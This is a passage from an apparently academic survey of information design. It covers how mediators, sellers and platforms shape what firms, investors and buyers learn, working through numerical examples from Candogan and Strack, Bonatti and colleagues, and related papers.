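The loss can be this large only if the types contribute equally to the designer's payoff, since otherwise she can do better than 1/*n* by sending everybody the signal of the type that contributes most. A message that gets one type to do what she wants must also earn her nothing from any other type. In many applications this is unlikely, because the types want similar things. All three types of buyer, for example, want more units when quality is higher, so good news for one type also leads the others to buy more, and the best public rule reaches 99 percent of the optimum.

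## What changes when the agents' payoffs depend on each other's actions?

Each of the two firms sees only its own recommendation from the mediator, so it doesn't know its rival's cost, its rival's recommendation or the average demand behind the recommendations. The mediator can use this ignorance to coordinate the firms or to keep them from coordinating.

### What a firm needs to know

In Candogan and Strack's example, where demand lies between 4 and 12, firm 1's profit from producing a₁ units is

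a₁ · (demand − a₂ − a₁ − θ₁).

Demand and the rival's output enter only through their difference, the residual demand. A firm therefore needs to know only the average residual demand, given its recommendation:

| Cost | Produces one unit from | Produces two units from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |

A low-cost firm that hears "produce one" will comply if residual demand averages between 5 and 7. The mediator can meet this condition by giving this recommendation across a mix of cases in which the firm would choose a different output if it knew more.

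Suppose demand is 8.5, both costs are 4, and everybody knows this. If each firm produces one unit, each earns 2.5. But each then faces residual demand of 7.5, so each would rather produce two. Left to themselves, the firms can settle on one producing two units and earning 3 while the other produces one and earns 1.5. If both produce two, each earns only 1.

A mediator can do better by choosing the outputs (1, 1), (2, 1) or (1, 2) with probability 1/3 each and telling each firm only its own. A firm told to produce one unit thinks its rival is equally likely to produce one or two. Residual demand then averages 7, so the firm is willing to comply. Joint profit rises from 4.5 to 4.67. Myerson's mediator did the same for the tough and soft players, and here too the gain disappears if either firm learns what the other was told.

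Hiding demand as well lets the mediator keep a firm out of the market. Suppose again that both costs are known to be 4. The mediator tells both firms to produce nothing when demand is between 4 and 5. When demand is between 8 and 8.7, she tosses a coin to choose one firm, tells it to produce two units, and tells the other to produce nothing. A firm told to produce nothing can't tell whether demand is low or its rival is producing two units. Its residual demand averages 4.98, just under the 5 it needs, so it stays out.

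If the firms knew that demand was between 8 and 8.7, together they would produce three units and earn about 4.05. With the mediator's help they produce two and earn 4.7, while consumer surplus falls from 4.5 to 2.

### What a mediator can achieve

Candogan and Strack ask which combinations of consumer surplus and total profit a mediator can achieve when the firms' costs are private. They trace the edge of the achievable set by solving the program with different weights on the two quantities. On this edge they mark six points: the highest and lowest consumer surplus, profit and welfare, which is the sum of the other two. The highest consumer surplus is more than twice the lowest, and the same is true of profit.

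They find that welfare is lowest when the firms learn nothing about demand or each other's costs. We can calculate welfare in this case by hand. Demand averages 8. If each firm expects its rival to produce one unit, residual demand averages 7, so both low-cost and high-cost firms are willing to produce one unit. Consumer surplus is 2²/2 = 2. A low-cost firm earns 2 and a high-cost firm earns 0, so total profit averages 2 and welfare is 4.

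No incentive-compatible rule can push welfare lower:

1. A low-cost firm can ignore its recommendation and always produce two units, which earns it 4 minus twice its rival's average output. A high-cost firm can always produce one, which earns it 1 minus its rival's average output.
2. The rival's output may depend on the firm's report, but the firm can choose whichever report makes it lower. It therefore faces no more than the rival's overall average output.
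3. Averaging over costs and adding up the two firms, total profit is at least 5 − 1.5 · E[Q], where Q is total output.
4. Since Q is a whole number, (Q − 1)(Q − 2) is never negative, so consumer surplus Q²/2 is at least 1.5 · Q − 1.
5. Adding the two bounds, welfare is at least 4.

(The firms can also end up with a welfare of 5 without any information, if low-cost firms produce two units and high-cost firms none. A mediator who wants low welfare picks the other equilibrium.)

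To see how much information can matter, suppose instead that both firms know demand and both costs, and play an equilibrium at each level of demand:

| | Consumer surplus | Total profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms know only their own costs and produce one unit each | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Firms know demand and both costs | 2.94 | 3.81 | 6.75 |

The mediator's best rules are more complicated than either of these. Candogan and Strack find that a mediator who maximises profit often recommends unequal outputs, such as two units for one firm and none for the other, while one who maximises consumer surplus more often recommends one unit each. If costs are equal, the split of two units doesn't directly affect consumer surplus or total profit, so the difference must come from which recommendations the firms are willing to obey. For example, a firm may stay out because it thinks demand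 may be very low. The profit-maximising rule also uses a larger number of different recommendations.

On average over demand, the firms produce more when their costs are lower, but this isn't true at every level of demand. Under the rule that is best for consumers, two firms with costs of 6 and 6 produce more in total than two firms with costs of 4 and 6 at some high levels of demand. Obedience restricts only averages, so the mediator can assign a cost pair's large outputs to the levels of demand where they are most persuasive.

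### Why firms lie about their costs

If the mediator tried to reproduce the last row of the table by asking firms for their costs and recommending the outputs that fully informed firms would choose, a high-cost firm would lie. When it claims a cost of 4, the mediator often tells its rival to produce less, and the lying firm profits from the higher price. We calculate that it earns 0.78 on average by being honest, and 0.83 by claiming a cost of 4 and then producing one unit when told to produce two and nothing otherwise.

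In a game, an agent's false report changes what everyone else does as well as what the agent learns, which creates a reason to misreport that doesn't exist with a single agent.

Bonatti and colleagues study the same temptation in a model where it can be worked out exactly. Each of *n* players chooses any real number, and player *i*'s best response to the others is

aᵢ = r · (sum of the others' actions) + s · ω + t · θᵢ.

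Actions are strategic complements if *r* is positive and strategic substitutes if *r* is negative. With complements, each player wants to do more when the others do more, as when competing firms set prices. Competing firms' output choices are an example of substitutes. The state and the types are independent and normally distributed. The designer uses Gaussian mechanisms, in which each recommendation is a linear function of the state and the reports, possibly with normal noise added.

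For a concrete case, take two firms that sell the same good at a price of ω minus half their total output. Then firm 1's best response is ω − θ₁ − a₂/2, so *r* = −1/2, *s* = 1 and *t* = −1. Suppose that ω − θᵢ averages 15, and that demand ω and each cost have a variance of 1. (Normal distributions allow negative outputs and costs, but these are very unlikely if the averages are large enough.)

Averaging a firm's best response over everything it might hear shows that its average output must equal 15 minus half of itself, so each firm produces 10 on average under every obedient rule. A firm that follows a recommended output of a earns a²/2 on average, so its expected profit is half the square of its average output plus half the variance of its output. Since information can't change average output, it helps firms only by making their outputs more variable.

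Obedience also restricts how outputs respond to costs. When firm 1's cost rises by one unit, its recommended output must fall by one unit, plus half of whatever its rival's output rises by. In general,

Cov(aᵢ, θᵢ) = r · Σ Cov(aⱼ, θᵢ) + t · Var(θᵢ),

where the sum runs over the other players.

### What double deviations rule out

A firm that lies about its cost also disobeys. As we saw, if it claims a cost one unit too high, its best response is to produce one unit more than it hears. We can use this to compare two possible costs that are one unit apart. Write A_L and A_H for the average recommended output after the lower and the higher report, V_L and V_H for the variances, and p_L and p_H for the fees the designer charges. Both types are honest if

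½A_L² + ½V_L − p_L ≥ ½(A_H + 1)² + ½V_H − p_H

½A_H² + ½V_H − p_H ≥ ½(A_L − 1)² + ½V_L − p_L.

Adding these cancels the fees and the variances, and leaves A_L − A_H ≥ 1. Whatever the designer charges, a firm's average recommended output must fall by at least one unit when its reported cost rises by one. By obedience, this means that the rival's average output can't fall when the firm reports a higher cost. Bonatti and colleagues state the general condition as

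r · t · Cov(aⱼ, θᵢ) ≥ 0.

If the players had to follow their recommendations after lying, the designer would only need the average recommendation to fall, however slightly, as cost rises. Because the players can disobey, the designer must meet a strictly stronger condition.

In a Gaussian mechanism the recommendation has the same variance after every report, so V_L and V_H cancel from each inequality. Without fees, and with positive outputs, the first inequality then requires A_L to be at least A_H + 1, and the second requires it to be at most A_H + 1. The two are therefore equal, so the rival's average output can't depend on the firm's report. This is why Bonatti and colleagues' platform can convey information only about the common state unless its fees depend on the reports.

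It can still do that much, because every type values information about the state equally. With a single player, knowing ω is worth s² · Var(ω)/2 whatever his type is, so the designer can charge everybody the same price and nobody has a reason to lie about his type. The value of information about rivals does depend on type, because a report that makes the rival produce less is worth more to a firm that produces more.

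To pass on information about costs, the designer has to charge a firm more when it reports a lower cost. Suppose she recommends the outputs that fully informed firms would choose. A firm's output then falls by 4/3 when its own cost rises by one, and its rival's rises by 2/3. If a firm with average cost understates that cost by one unit, it receives an average recommendation of 11.33 and produces 10.33. Before fees, it earns 3.39 more than it would by reporting truthfully. Under Bonatti and colleagues' payment rule, the lower report raises its fee by 3.56, so understating its cost is unprofitable.

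### Can reports matter without payments?

Candogan and Strack's mediator never charges anyone, but her recommendations can depend on both firms' reports. For example, she can announce demand and ignore the reports unless demand is between 5 and 6. When it is between 5 and 6, she tells a firm that reported a cost of 4 to produce one unit and a firm that reported a cost of 6 to produce nothing. If both reported 4, she tosses a coin to decide which one produces.

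A low-cost firm's recommendation now depends on its rival's report. It is always told to produce if the rival reports a cost of 6, but only half the time if the rival reports 4. Both firms still report honestly. In this range of demand, a high-cost firm can't make a profit even as a monopolist, so it gains nothing from its rival's restraint. A low-cost firm earns 0.375 on average by reporting honestly. If it claims a cost of 6, it is always told not to produce, and if it produces anyway it earns 0 on average, because half the time a low-cost rival is producing too.

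Neither paper compares the two models, but their conditions suggest two differences. First, outputs in the Cournot example can't go below zero, so a high-cost firm can be certain to stay out, in which case it doesn't care what its rival does. Outputs in the Gaussian model have no lower limit, and almost every type cares about its rival's output. Second, costs take only two values in the Cournot example but vary continuously in the Gaussian model, so some other type always has nearly the same cost.

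The other difference is that a designer outside the Gaussian class can pay in information. If we let V_L and V_H differ in the two inequalities and again set the fees to zero, the rival's output can respond a little. Suppose A_L is larger than A_H + 1 by a small amount *e*. Both types are honest if V_H − V_L lies between

2e · A_H + e² and 2e · (A_H + 1) + e².

A firm that reports a high cost then faces more output from its rival, and the designer compensates it with better information. But better information can make up for only a small increase in the rival's output. With A_H = 10 and *e* = 0.01, the difference in variances must be between about 0.20 and 0.22. With *e* = 1/3, as when firms are fully informed, it would have to be about 7, but a fully informed firm's output has a variance of only 0.89 for a given cost. The inequalities are necessary for such a rule, but the designer would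 also have to find recommendations that satisfy obedience. Bonatti and colleagues note that a non-Gaussian rule can separate a recommendation's average from its variance, and they use this to explain why a seller might earn more outside the Gaussian class.

*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) reaches similarly restrictive results for firms that report to a mediator, without payments, after learning their private information. If that information is about their costs, no informative communication is possible. If it is about demand, communication can be informative only when the lowest possible demand is far enough from the mean.

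### What the firms, a seller and consumers would choose

Bonatti and colleagues solve for the best Gaussian mechanism for different designers when fees are available. We applied their formulas to the two firms above. The first three columns of numbers show how much a firm's recommended output changes when demand, its own cost or its rival's cost rises by one unit. Profits are before fees.

| Rule | Demand | Own cost | Rival's cost | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
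|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 50.50 | 100.50 |
| Reveal demand | 0.67 | −1 | 0 | 50.72 | 100.94 |
| Reveal demand and both costs | 0.67 | −1.33 | 0.67 | 51.33 | 100.67 |
| Best for the firms | 0.40 | −1.45 | 0.90 | 51.54 | 100.31 |
| Best for a seller of recommendations | 0.34 | −1.46 | 0.91 | 51.53 | 100.26 |
| Best for consumers | 0.70 | −1.04 | 0.08 | 50.79 | 100.95 |

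The differences are small compared with the averages because information can't change average output. Only the first two rules work without fees that depend on the report.

The best rule for the firms makes outputs respond more to costs and less to demand than full information would. Firms with different costs then produce very different amounts, and one expands when the other contracts. Total output varies less, which hurts consumers because their surplus is a quarter of total output squared and so rises with the variance of total output. Bonatti and colleagues prove that the firms' best rule also makes actions respond more to types and less to the state when actions are complements, where the aim is to make them move together.

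These firms lose nothing when the designer has to ask for their types. The best rule subject only to obedience satisfies the condition on covariances, so the designer can add fees that make truthful reporting worthwhile without changing any recommendation. If the firms jointly own the platform, they can return the average fee to each member.

In this example, the designer adds noise only when the variance of costs is below about 1.25 percent of the variance of demand. Costs then differ too little to make the firms' outputs diverge, so she uses noise that raises one firm's output whenever it lowers the other's.

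A seller who wants to maximise revenue must leave the firms some profit, because a firm can misreport its cost. The gap between her rule and the one the firms prefer depends on how profitable the market is. With an average output of 10, she relies slightly more on costs than the firms would like. In a market with low average output, she would rely on costs less.

Bonatti and colleagues prove that when firms compete on price and each has private information about demand for its own product, consumers do best if the designer tells the firms nothing. A designer who ignored incentives would want one firm's price to fall when its rival reported high demand, but no fees can make firms report truthfully under such a rule. If she doesn't use reports, information about common demand only helps firms charge more when consumers want the product most. The paper also shows that a designer who cares about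 both consumers and firms reveals nothing when consumers get at least half the weight.

Bonatti and colleagues' main illustration is RealPage, which faced a US antitrust case over the rent recommendations it sells to landlords. Rents are strategic complements, so in the model the platform that is best for landlords makes rents move together, and tenants would prefer it to share no information. Some landlords can let such software accept its own recommendations automatically. The platform then no longer has to make them willing to follow its recommendations, and with suitable fees it can set the prices that maximise their joint profit. Bonatti and colleagues don't estimate what RealPage's software did.

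### Smooth games without type reports

The same linear best responses make the problem easier when agents have no private types. Miyashita and Ui (2025), in *LQG Information Design*, study agents in a network who respond to their neighbours' actions and to an uncertain, normally distributed state. The designer's objective is quadratic.

Average actions are again the same under every obedient rule, so the designer only has to choose the variances and covariances of actions and states. Obedience gives linear equations in these numbers, and her objective is also linear in them. The only other requirement is that the covariance matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the variables has a negative variance. The problem is therefore a semidefinite program, which standard software solves quickly. Miyashita and Ui prove that the designer loses nothing by using only normally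 distributed signals.

Suppose there are two investors, the state θ has mean 0 and variance 1, and each investor's best response is θ minus half the other's investment. The designer wants to maximise the sum of their payoffs, and each investor's payoff is half the variance of his investment. If she tells both investors θ, each invests 2θ/3, with a variance of 0.44. She does better by recommending

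a₁ = θ/2 + ε and a₂ = θ/2 − ε,

where ε is normal noise with a variance of 1/4. Each investment then has a variance of 0.5. An investor who hears a₁ estimates that θ is a₁ and that the other investor's recommendation averages 0, so he complies.

Neither investor knows the state, but their recommendations add up to exactly θ. Miyashita and Ui prove that the agents' recommendations together always reveal the state when the designer maximises the agents' total payoff. She tells every agent the state if their actions are strategic complements, but only part of it if they are strong enough substitutes, because shared information makes their actions move together. In the second case, how much she reveals depends on the network's chromatic number, the smallest number of colours needed to colour the agents so that no two neighbours match.

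The noise in this example is consistent with Candogan and Strack's theorem that a designer doesn't need lotteries. With several agents, the theorem requires finitely many actions, but these investors can choose any amount.

Miyashita and Ui also prove strong duality, meaning that some set of multipliers on the obedience conditions gives an upper bound equal to the designer's payoff from the best rule. A designer can therefore check whether a rule is optimal by testing whether its actions and the state satisfy a linear equation that the multipliers determine.

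They compare this with work by Alex Smolin and Takuro Yamashita on a wider class of games, in which payoffs are smooth and concave but need not be quadratic. There the designer chooses a probability distribution over actions and states, so the linear program has infinitely many variables. Smolin and Yamashita prove weak duality, so any suitable multipliers give an upper bound on what every rule can earn. Unlike strong duality, this doesn't guarantee that the best rule reaches one of these bounds.

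## Which assumptions do the results need?

Candogan and Strack assume that the state has a continuous distribution, that payoffs are linear in it, and that agents' types are independent of it. They also assume that the designer can commit to a disclosure policy, that the agents play the equilibrium she prefers, and that there are no payments. Each assumption supports a different step of the argument, and some are much easier to drop than others.

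### A state without mass points

The carving slides a block of states with a fixed probability until the block has the right average, and mass points can make this impossible. If all innocent defendants share one state with probability 0.7 and all guilty defendants share another, every set of states has probability 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, so the prosecutor can't find one with probability 0.6. Without a lottery, he convicts 30 of every 100 defendants instead of 60. Candogan and Strack point out that any continuous distribution of the state will do, even one without a density.

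Only the carving fails. The *p*'s and *z*'s still determine everyone's payoffs, and the inequalities for a mean-preserving contraction still hold if F⁻¹ is the quantile function, so the convex program still finds the best *p*'s and *z*'s.

We can also repair the approach by partitioning the line from 0 to 1 instead of the states. Each state gets an interval as long as its probability, so innocence gets 0 to 0.7 and guilt gets 0.7 to 1. The designer then draws a random point from the true state's interval. The prosecutor's "convict" set runs from 0.4 to 1, so an innocent defendant's point lands in it with probability 0.3/0.7, the usual 3/7.

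The designer needs to randomise only in a state whose stretch contains a cutoff, and a laminar partition with *n* sets has at most 2(n − 1) cutoffs. For example, if demand has 100 possible levels and a single firm has three possible outputs, the designer randomises at no more than four demand levels for each reported cost.

Two other papers are relevant to this assumption. *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction* (2021) proves that when the state space is large, some optimal rule is a deterministic function of the state, even if payoffs aren't linear in the state. *Information Design Possibility Set* (2018) shows that with finitely many states and types, a designer who screens needs only finitely many posteriors, even if the agent has infinitely many actions.

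### A single number that matters

Suppose a buyer cares about both the quality and the durability of a product. If payoffs are linear in both, the designer can still summarise each recommendation by its probability and its average state, but the average is now a pair of numbers.

Wang (2026) notes in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* that the inequalities for a mean-preserving contraction have no direct analogue in several dimensions. The carving also has no starting point there, because it begins with the highest mean and pairs of numbers have no natural order.

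Wang replaces the pooling intervals with convex cells, which in two dimensions can be points, line segments or areas. The designer pools states only within a cell. If the cells' boundaries have zero probability, some optimal rule uses at most d + 1 posterior means in each cell of dimension *d*. When d = 1, the limit is two, the same as for an agent without private information. If the boundaries have positive probability, states on them can contribute to the messages of several cells. Distributions of means that aren't mixtures of others still satisfy a version of the limit, but so do some mixtures.

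In Wang's example, a state (x₁, x₂) is uniform on the unit square and the sender's payoff is the product of the two posterior means, m₁m₂. This equals

¼(m₁ + m₂)² − ¼(m₁ − m₂)².

By Jensen's inequality, the average of the first term is at most ¼E[(x₁ + x₂)²] = 7/24, and the second term can only lower the payoff. The sender reaches 7/24, or about 0.292, by announcing only the sum x₁ + x₂, because both coordinates then have the same posterior mean. Revealing everything or nothing would earn 0.25. The best rule has infinitely many messages, one for each diagonal line segment on which the sum is constant.

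*The Extreme Points of Fusions* (Kleiner, Moldovanu and colleagues, 2024) studies rules with finitely many messages that are uniquely best for some payoff that changes with the posterior mean at a limited rate. It shows that the cells of such a rule form a power diagram. In a power diagram, each centre has a weight, and each state belongs to the centre for which the squared distance minus the weight is smallest, so the borders between cells are straight.

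Chen and colleagues extend their guarantee for interval rules to *m* dimensions. A rule that sends one message for each convex set of states earns at least 1/(m + 1) of the best payoff achievable with the same number of messages. They start from an optimal rule with at most m + 1 messages in each cell and keep only the most useful message in each. If the sets must be rectangles, the guarantee shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

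All these results concern an agent with no private type, so they don't allow for honesty constraints.

### Types that carry no information about the state

Suppose ω is uniform on [0, 1] and the agent has a private clue. He is an optimist with probability ω and a pessimist otherwise. The designer is choosing between two messages, each of which she would send with probability 0.4:

| The message covers | Average state without a clue | Optimist's average | Pessimist's average |
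|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0 to 0.2, and 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The two messages have the same *p* and *z*, but an optimist who earns ω − 0.6 from acting would act only after the message that covers the extreme states. Replacing the designer's rule with a laminar one that has the same *p*'s and *z*'s can therefore change what the agents want to do, so the proof of Theorem 1 fails.

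As with the optimist earlier, the payoffs of such types depend on the averages of both ω and ω². The state is then two-dimensional, (ω, ω²), and the difficulties of multidimensional problems apply again. More types with clues of different shapes can add more dimensions.

With two actions, the best rule still has Guo and Shmaya's nested-interval form if their conditions hold. Doval and Skreta's bound on the number of messages still applies with finitely many states, because it holds however payoffs depend on the state.

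### A designer who keeps her word

The designer promises to follow her rule after she has seen the state and not to exploit the agents' reports.

Suppose ω is uniform and the receiver's cost of acting is either 0.6 or 0.8. If he reports 0.6, the sender has promised to recommend acting when ω is above 0.4, which gives him an expected payoff of 0.06. Once she knows his cost, she would rather recommend acting whenever ω is above 0.2, which gives him an expected payoff of zero. A receiver who expects this won't report a low cost. She can avoid the problem here by not asking for his cost, since a public signal also gets him to act with an average probability of 0.45.

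The public signal we found sends a message with mean 0.8 when ω is between 0.65 and 0.95, and one with mean 0.6 for the other states above 0.4. Suppose the sender sees the state before choosing what to disclose, and can't lie but can prove any true fact. At ω = 0.97 she is supposed to send the message with mean 0.6, which persuades only the low-cost type. She would rather prove the state and persuade both types.

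A different partition with the same means removes this temptation. The sender sends the lower message when ω is between 0.45 and 0.75, and the higher one when ω is between 0.4 and 0.45 or above 0.75. The highest state with the lower message is now 0.75, and proving that state wouldn't persuade the high-cost type. She therefore has no reason to deviate and gets 0.45 without commitment.

As we saw, Shishkin and colleagues prove that laminar partitions of this kind are the hardest for a sender to break. They also work out when commitment makes a difference. With two actions it never does. With three or more, the sender gets the full commitment payoff if that payoff is sufficiently convex in the receiver's cutoffs. Their seller of a product with an add-on fails this condition if he earns 0.6 from the product alone. The best he can do without commitment is:

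| Recommendation | Quality |
|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0 to 0.191 |
| Buy the product | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Buy the bundle | 0.191 to 0.25, and 0.75 to 1 |

The seller earns 0.609 on average, compared with 0.6125 under commitment, so he loses less than 1 percent. The result depends on the buyer having few actions. If she could buy any fraction of the product, every slightly better seller would want to prove his quality, and every equilibrium would reveal everything.

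A sender without commitment also can't use the prosecutor's lottery, because he would randomise only between actions that are worth the same to him. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, with finitely many states, if all the messages he might send in any given state lead to the same action, he can group the states by action and announce only the group without changing his payoff.

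The seller might not get the commitment payoff even when he could, because the same game also has an equilibrium in which he reveals the exact quality. He reveals it because the buyer assumes the worst about anything he withholds.

### Agents who play the designer's preferred equilibrium

The incentive constraint makes honesty and obedience *an* equilibrium, but there may be others. With one agent, others exist only when the agent is indifferent between actions. The prosecutor can remove the judge's indifference by sending *g* slightly less often for innocent defendants, so that the judge strictly prefers to convict after seeing *g*.

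With several agents, it can matter a great deal which equilibrium they play. In the last section, a mediator raised the joint profit of two firms from 4.5 to 4.67 when demand was 8.5 and both costs were 4. But the firms could ignore her. If firm 1 always produces two units and firm 2 always produces one, neither wants to change, whatever she recommends.

The problem is worst when agents want to do what the others do. Suppose two investors each decide whether to invest. The state is good with probability 0.25. Investing earns 2 in the good state and −2 in the bad one, plus 1 if the other investor joins in and minus 1 if he doesn't. Staying out earns 0. The designer wants as much investment as possible. What she can achieve depends on the equilibrium she expects:

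| Information | Equilibrium | Probability that both invest |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the designer | Her favourite | 1 |
| Best private messages | Worst for her | Just under 1/2 |
| Best public message | Worst for her | Just under 1/3 |

In the first row, she can choose to reveal nothing. Investing earns −1 on average before the bonus for investing together, so an investor who expects the other to join in is just willing to invest. But an investor who expects to be alone expects to earn −2, so there is also an equilibrium in which neither invests.

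If the designer wants to guard against the equilibrium that is worst for her, she can announce "invest" always in the good state and with probability *q* in the bad one. For investing to be the only equilibrium after this announcement, each investor must gain even if he invests alone. A lone investor earns 1 in the good state, which has probability 0.25, and −3 in the bad one. So 0.25 − 0.75 · 3*q* must be positive, which means *q* < 1/9.

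Private messages do better because each investor can be unsure of his place in a sequence. The designer draws a whole number *m*, with nearly equal probabilities for neighbouring numbers, and gives one investor *m* + 1 and the other *m* + 2, in random order. She arranges that an investor with a very low number knows the state is good, so he invests whatever the other does. An investor with the next number thinks the other is about equally likely to have a lower number, and so to invest, or a higher one. Even if the other stays out when his number is higher, the bonus and the penalty cancel on average. The investor therefore invests if the average state after "invest" is good enough on its own, which requires 0.25 · 2 − 0.75 · 2*q* to be positive, or *q* below 1/3. The same reasoning applies to each higher number in turn.

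Mathevet, Perego and Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, solved an investment game of this kind by working out how far a designer can manipulate what agents believe about the state and about each other's beliefs. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, then found a general condition, sequential obedience, for games with two actions in which each player gains more from the high action when others take it. The designer must be able to put the players in a random order such that each one strictly prefers the high action even if he expects only those before him to take it.

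Morris and colleagues also show that, under convexity conditions, the designer should get all players to choose the same action, even if their payoffs differ. This reduces her problem to persuading a single agent. In the example, the investors' gains from switching one after the other add up to 1 + 3 = 4 in the good state and −3 − 1 = −4 in the bad one. The designer can pool bad states with good ones as long as the average of this sum isn't negative, which again gives *q* = 1/3.

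The designer can get as close as she likes to 1/3 but not reach it. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) notes that this is typical when the designer expects the worst equilibrium. Some designers can avoid the problem by releasing information over time. In *Informational Puts* (2024), a designer who makes public announcements while the players act closes the gap between her favourite equilibrium and the one she can guarantee.

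Candogan and Strack's firms, by contrast, each want to produce less when their rival produces more. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) shows that, in games with a very large number of players, a designer can make her chosen outcome the only equilibrium outcome if the game has a strictly concave potential. The paper applies its results to Cournot competition, but the example of two firms that ignore the mediator shows that the uniqueness result doesn't carry over to small markets.

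### No payments

With one agent, payments fit easily into Candogan and Strack's convex program. Suppose the designer charges a fee T(θ) for reporting θ, where a negative fee is a payment to the agent. The honesty condition becomes

Σ_a′ y(a′, θ, θ′) − T(θ′) ≤ Σ_a [u₁(a, θ) · z(a, θ) + u₂(a, θ) · p(a, θ)] − T(θ),

and her objective gains Σ_θ φ(θ) · T(θ). The fees enter linearly, so the problem is still convex, and she can still convert the solution into a laminar partition because the carving uses only the *p*'s and *z*'s.

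Fees don't always help. Consider the sender who wants the receiver with a cost of 0.6 or 0.8 to act. The low-cost type must not gain by claiming the higher cost, and the high-cost type must not gain by claiming the lower cost and then never acting:

z₈ − 0.6p₈ − T₈ ≤ z₆ − 0.6p₆ − T₆

−T₆ ≤ z₈ − 0.8p₈ − T₈.

When we add these, the fees cancel and leave 0.2p₈ ≤ z₆ − 0.6p₆. This condition also limited the sender to 0.45 without fees, so she can't get the receiver to act more often by charging or paying him for his report. If she paid everyone who reported a low cost, the high-cost type would take the money and not act.

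The sender can do better if she observes the receiver's action. Suppose she uses the rules she would use if she knew his cost, and pays a receiver who reported a cost of 0.6 an extra 0.1 each time he acts. The low-cost type then acts whenever ω is above 0.2 and earns 0.08, as much as he would by lying. The high-cost type doesn't gain by reporting 0.6, because he would lose 0.2 on average when he acted on that advice, more than the payment of 0.1. The average probability of acting rises to 0.6, and the sender pays 0.04 on average. Candogan and Strack's extension allows for payments like these, because with finitely many actions a finite list of payments covers every case.

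### Selling information

A seller of data may care only about the fee, not what the buyer does. *Screening Frontiers* (Yang 2026) studies a case close to Candogan and Strack's, in which everyone agrees on how likely each state is and the buyer's private information concerns his decision problem. Higher types value all information more. In a symmetric setting with a uniform prior, the best menu depends on the shape of the buyers' payoffs. If higher types' payoffs are more convex in their beliefs, in a precise sense, the seller should offer signals that reveal the state with some probability and are otherwise pure noise. In the opposite case, she should sell only full information.

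*The Design and Price of Information* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2018) instead lets the buyer's type be his private belief about the state, a case Candogan and Strack rule out. Buyers can then disagree about which data are better. Suppose two lenders are equally likely to approach a credit bureau. A confident lender thinks a borrower will repay with probability 0.6 and would lend without data. A cautious one thinks the probability is 0.2 and would refuse. A correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake 0, so full information is worth 0.4 to the confident lender and 0.2 to the cautious one. The bureau earns 0.2 on average whether it sells full information to both at 0.2 or only to the confident lender at 0.4.

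The bureau can earn more by adding a second product, which flags half of the good borrowers and no bad ones. This is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the cautious lender, who now lends to the flagged borrowers. It is also worth 0.1 to the confident lender, who would refuse the unflagged borrowers. At a price of 0.1, he gains nothing by switching, so the bureau can still charge him 0.4 for full information. Its average revenue rises to 0.25.

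Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best menu always includes full information. With two states and two actions, it needs at most one partial product, even for a continuum of types. *Selling Training Data* (2026) arrives at a menu of the same form. In *Selling Information to a Competitor*, Falconer, Ratha and colleagues (2026) add a seller who loses τ for every unit by which the buyer's decisions improve. In the lending example, the same menu remains best as τ rises, but profit is proportional to 1 − τ, so a seller with τ of at least 1 can't gain by selling anything.

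These sellers can't make the price depend on the state. If they could, they would be able to exploit the buyers' different beliefs. For example, the bureau could sell the cautious lender full information for 0.2, on condition that he also takes a bet in which he pays 0.8 if the borrower repays and receives 0.2 if not. He considers the bet fair, but the confident lender would expect to lose 0.4 on it, so he wouldn't pose as cautious. The bureau could then charge each lender exactly what full information is worth to him and earn 0.3 on average. If types are independent of the state, all buyers have the same beliefs about it, so such bets don't help the seller.

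For the same reason, the seller may gain from a longer exchange of messages and payments when buyers' beliefs differ. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) notes that the best such protocol reduces to a menu of priced signals if all types have the same prior, but need not if their priors differ.

### Information and prices together

In Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2023), *Screening with Persuasion*, a seller chooses both what buyers learn about their own value *v* for quality and a menu of qualities and prices. The buyers know nothing in advance, so whatever they learn becomes private information that the seller must later pay them to reveal. In Candogan and Strack's model, by contrast, information is a reward for honesty.

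Suppose *v* is uniform on [0, 1] and quality *q* costs q²/2 to produce. If buyers know their values, the best menu offers a continuum of qualities to those with values above 1/2, and the seller earns 1/12 per buyer, or about 0.083. If she instead tells buyers only whether their value is above 1/3, those told "above" have an average value of 2/3. She sells them a quality of 2/3 at a price of 4/9, their full expected value for it, and earns 4/27 per buyer, or about 0.148.

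The optimal menu always has finitely many items, and buyers with neighbouring values get the same information. Giving a small group of neighbouring types the same information and quality hardly affects efficiency, but considerably reduces the surplus the seller must give them to report their types truthfully. The paper also gives conditions under which a single item is best.

### Outside options and competing designers

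The designer still needs at most |Θ| + 2 recommendations in each pooling interval if the agent can refuse the offer. Candogan and Strack's analysis already requires each type θ to earn at least e_θ, the most he could get by claiming to be another type. An outside option only replaces e_θ with the larger of e_θ and the option's value, so the number of side constraints doesn't change.

For example, suppose the low-cost receiver could earn 0.07 by consulting somebody else. The sender has to give him better information, so he acts with probability 0.54 instead of 0.6. He will now tell the truth as long as lying would earn him no more than 0.07, so she can get the high-cost type to act with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3. The average probability of acting falls from 0.45 to about 0.446.

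The outside option could be a rival designer's mechanism. Candogan and Strack consider several designers who each offer a mechanism to an agent who can observe only one of the mechanisms. Each designer takes the others' offers as given, so she faces the same problem as a single designer whose agent has an outside option, and she has a laminar best response.

Competition can force senders to reveal everything. Suppose two senders face a receiver who has a known cost of 0.6 and can observe only one of their signals. Each sender earns 1 if he picks her signal and acts. A single sender would leave him no expected gain and get him to act with probability 0.8. With two, each can win him over by offering slightly better information than the other, until both reveal ω fully. His expected gain is then 0.08, and he acts with probability 0.4. If he could observe both signals, he would combine them,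 so each sender would have to consider what her messages reveal together with her rival's.

### Delegation with a budget

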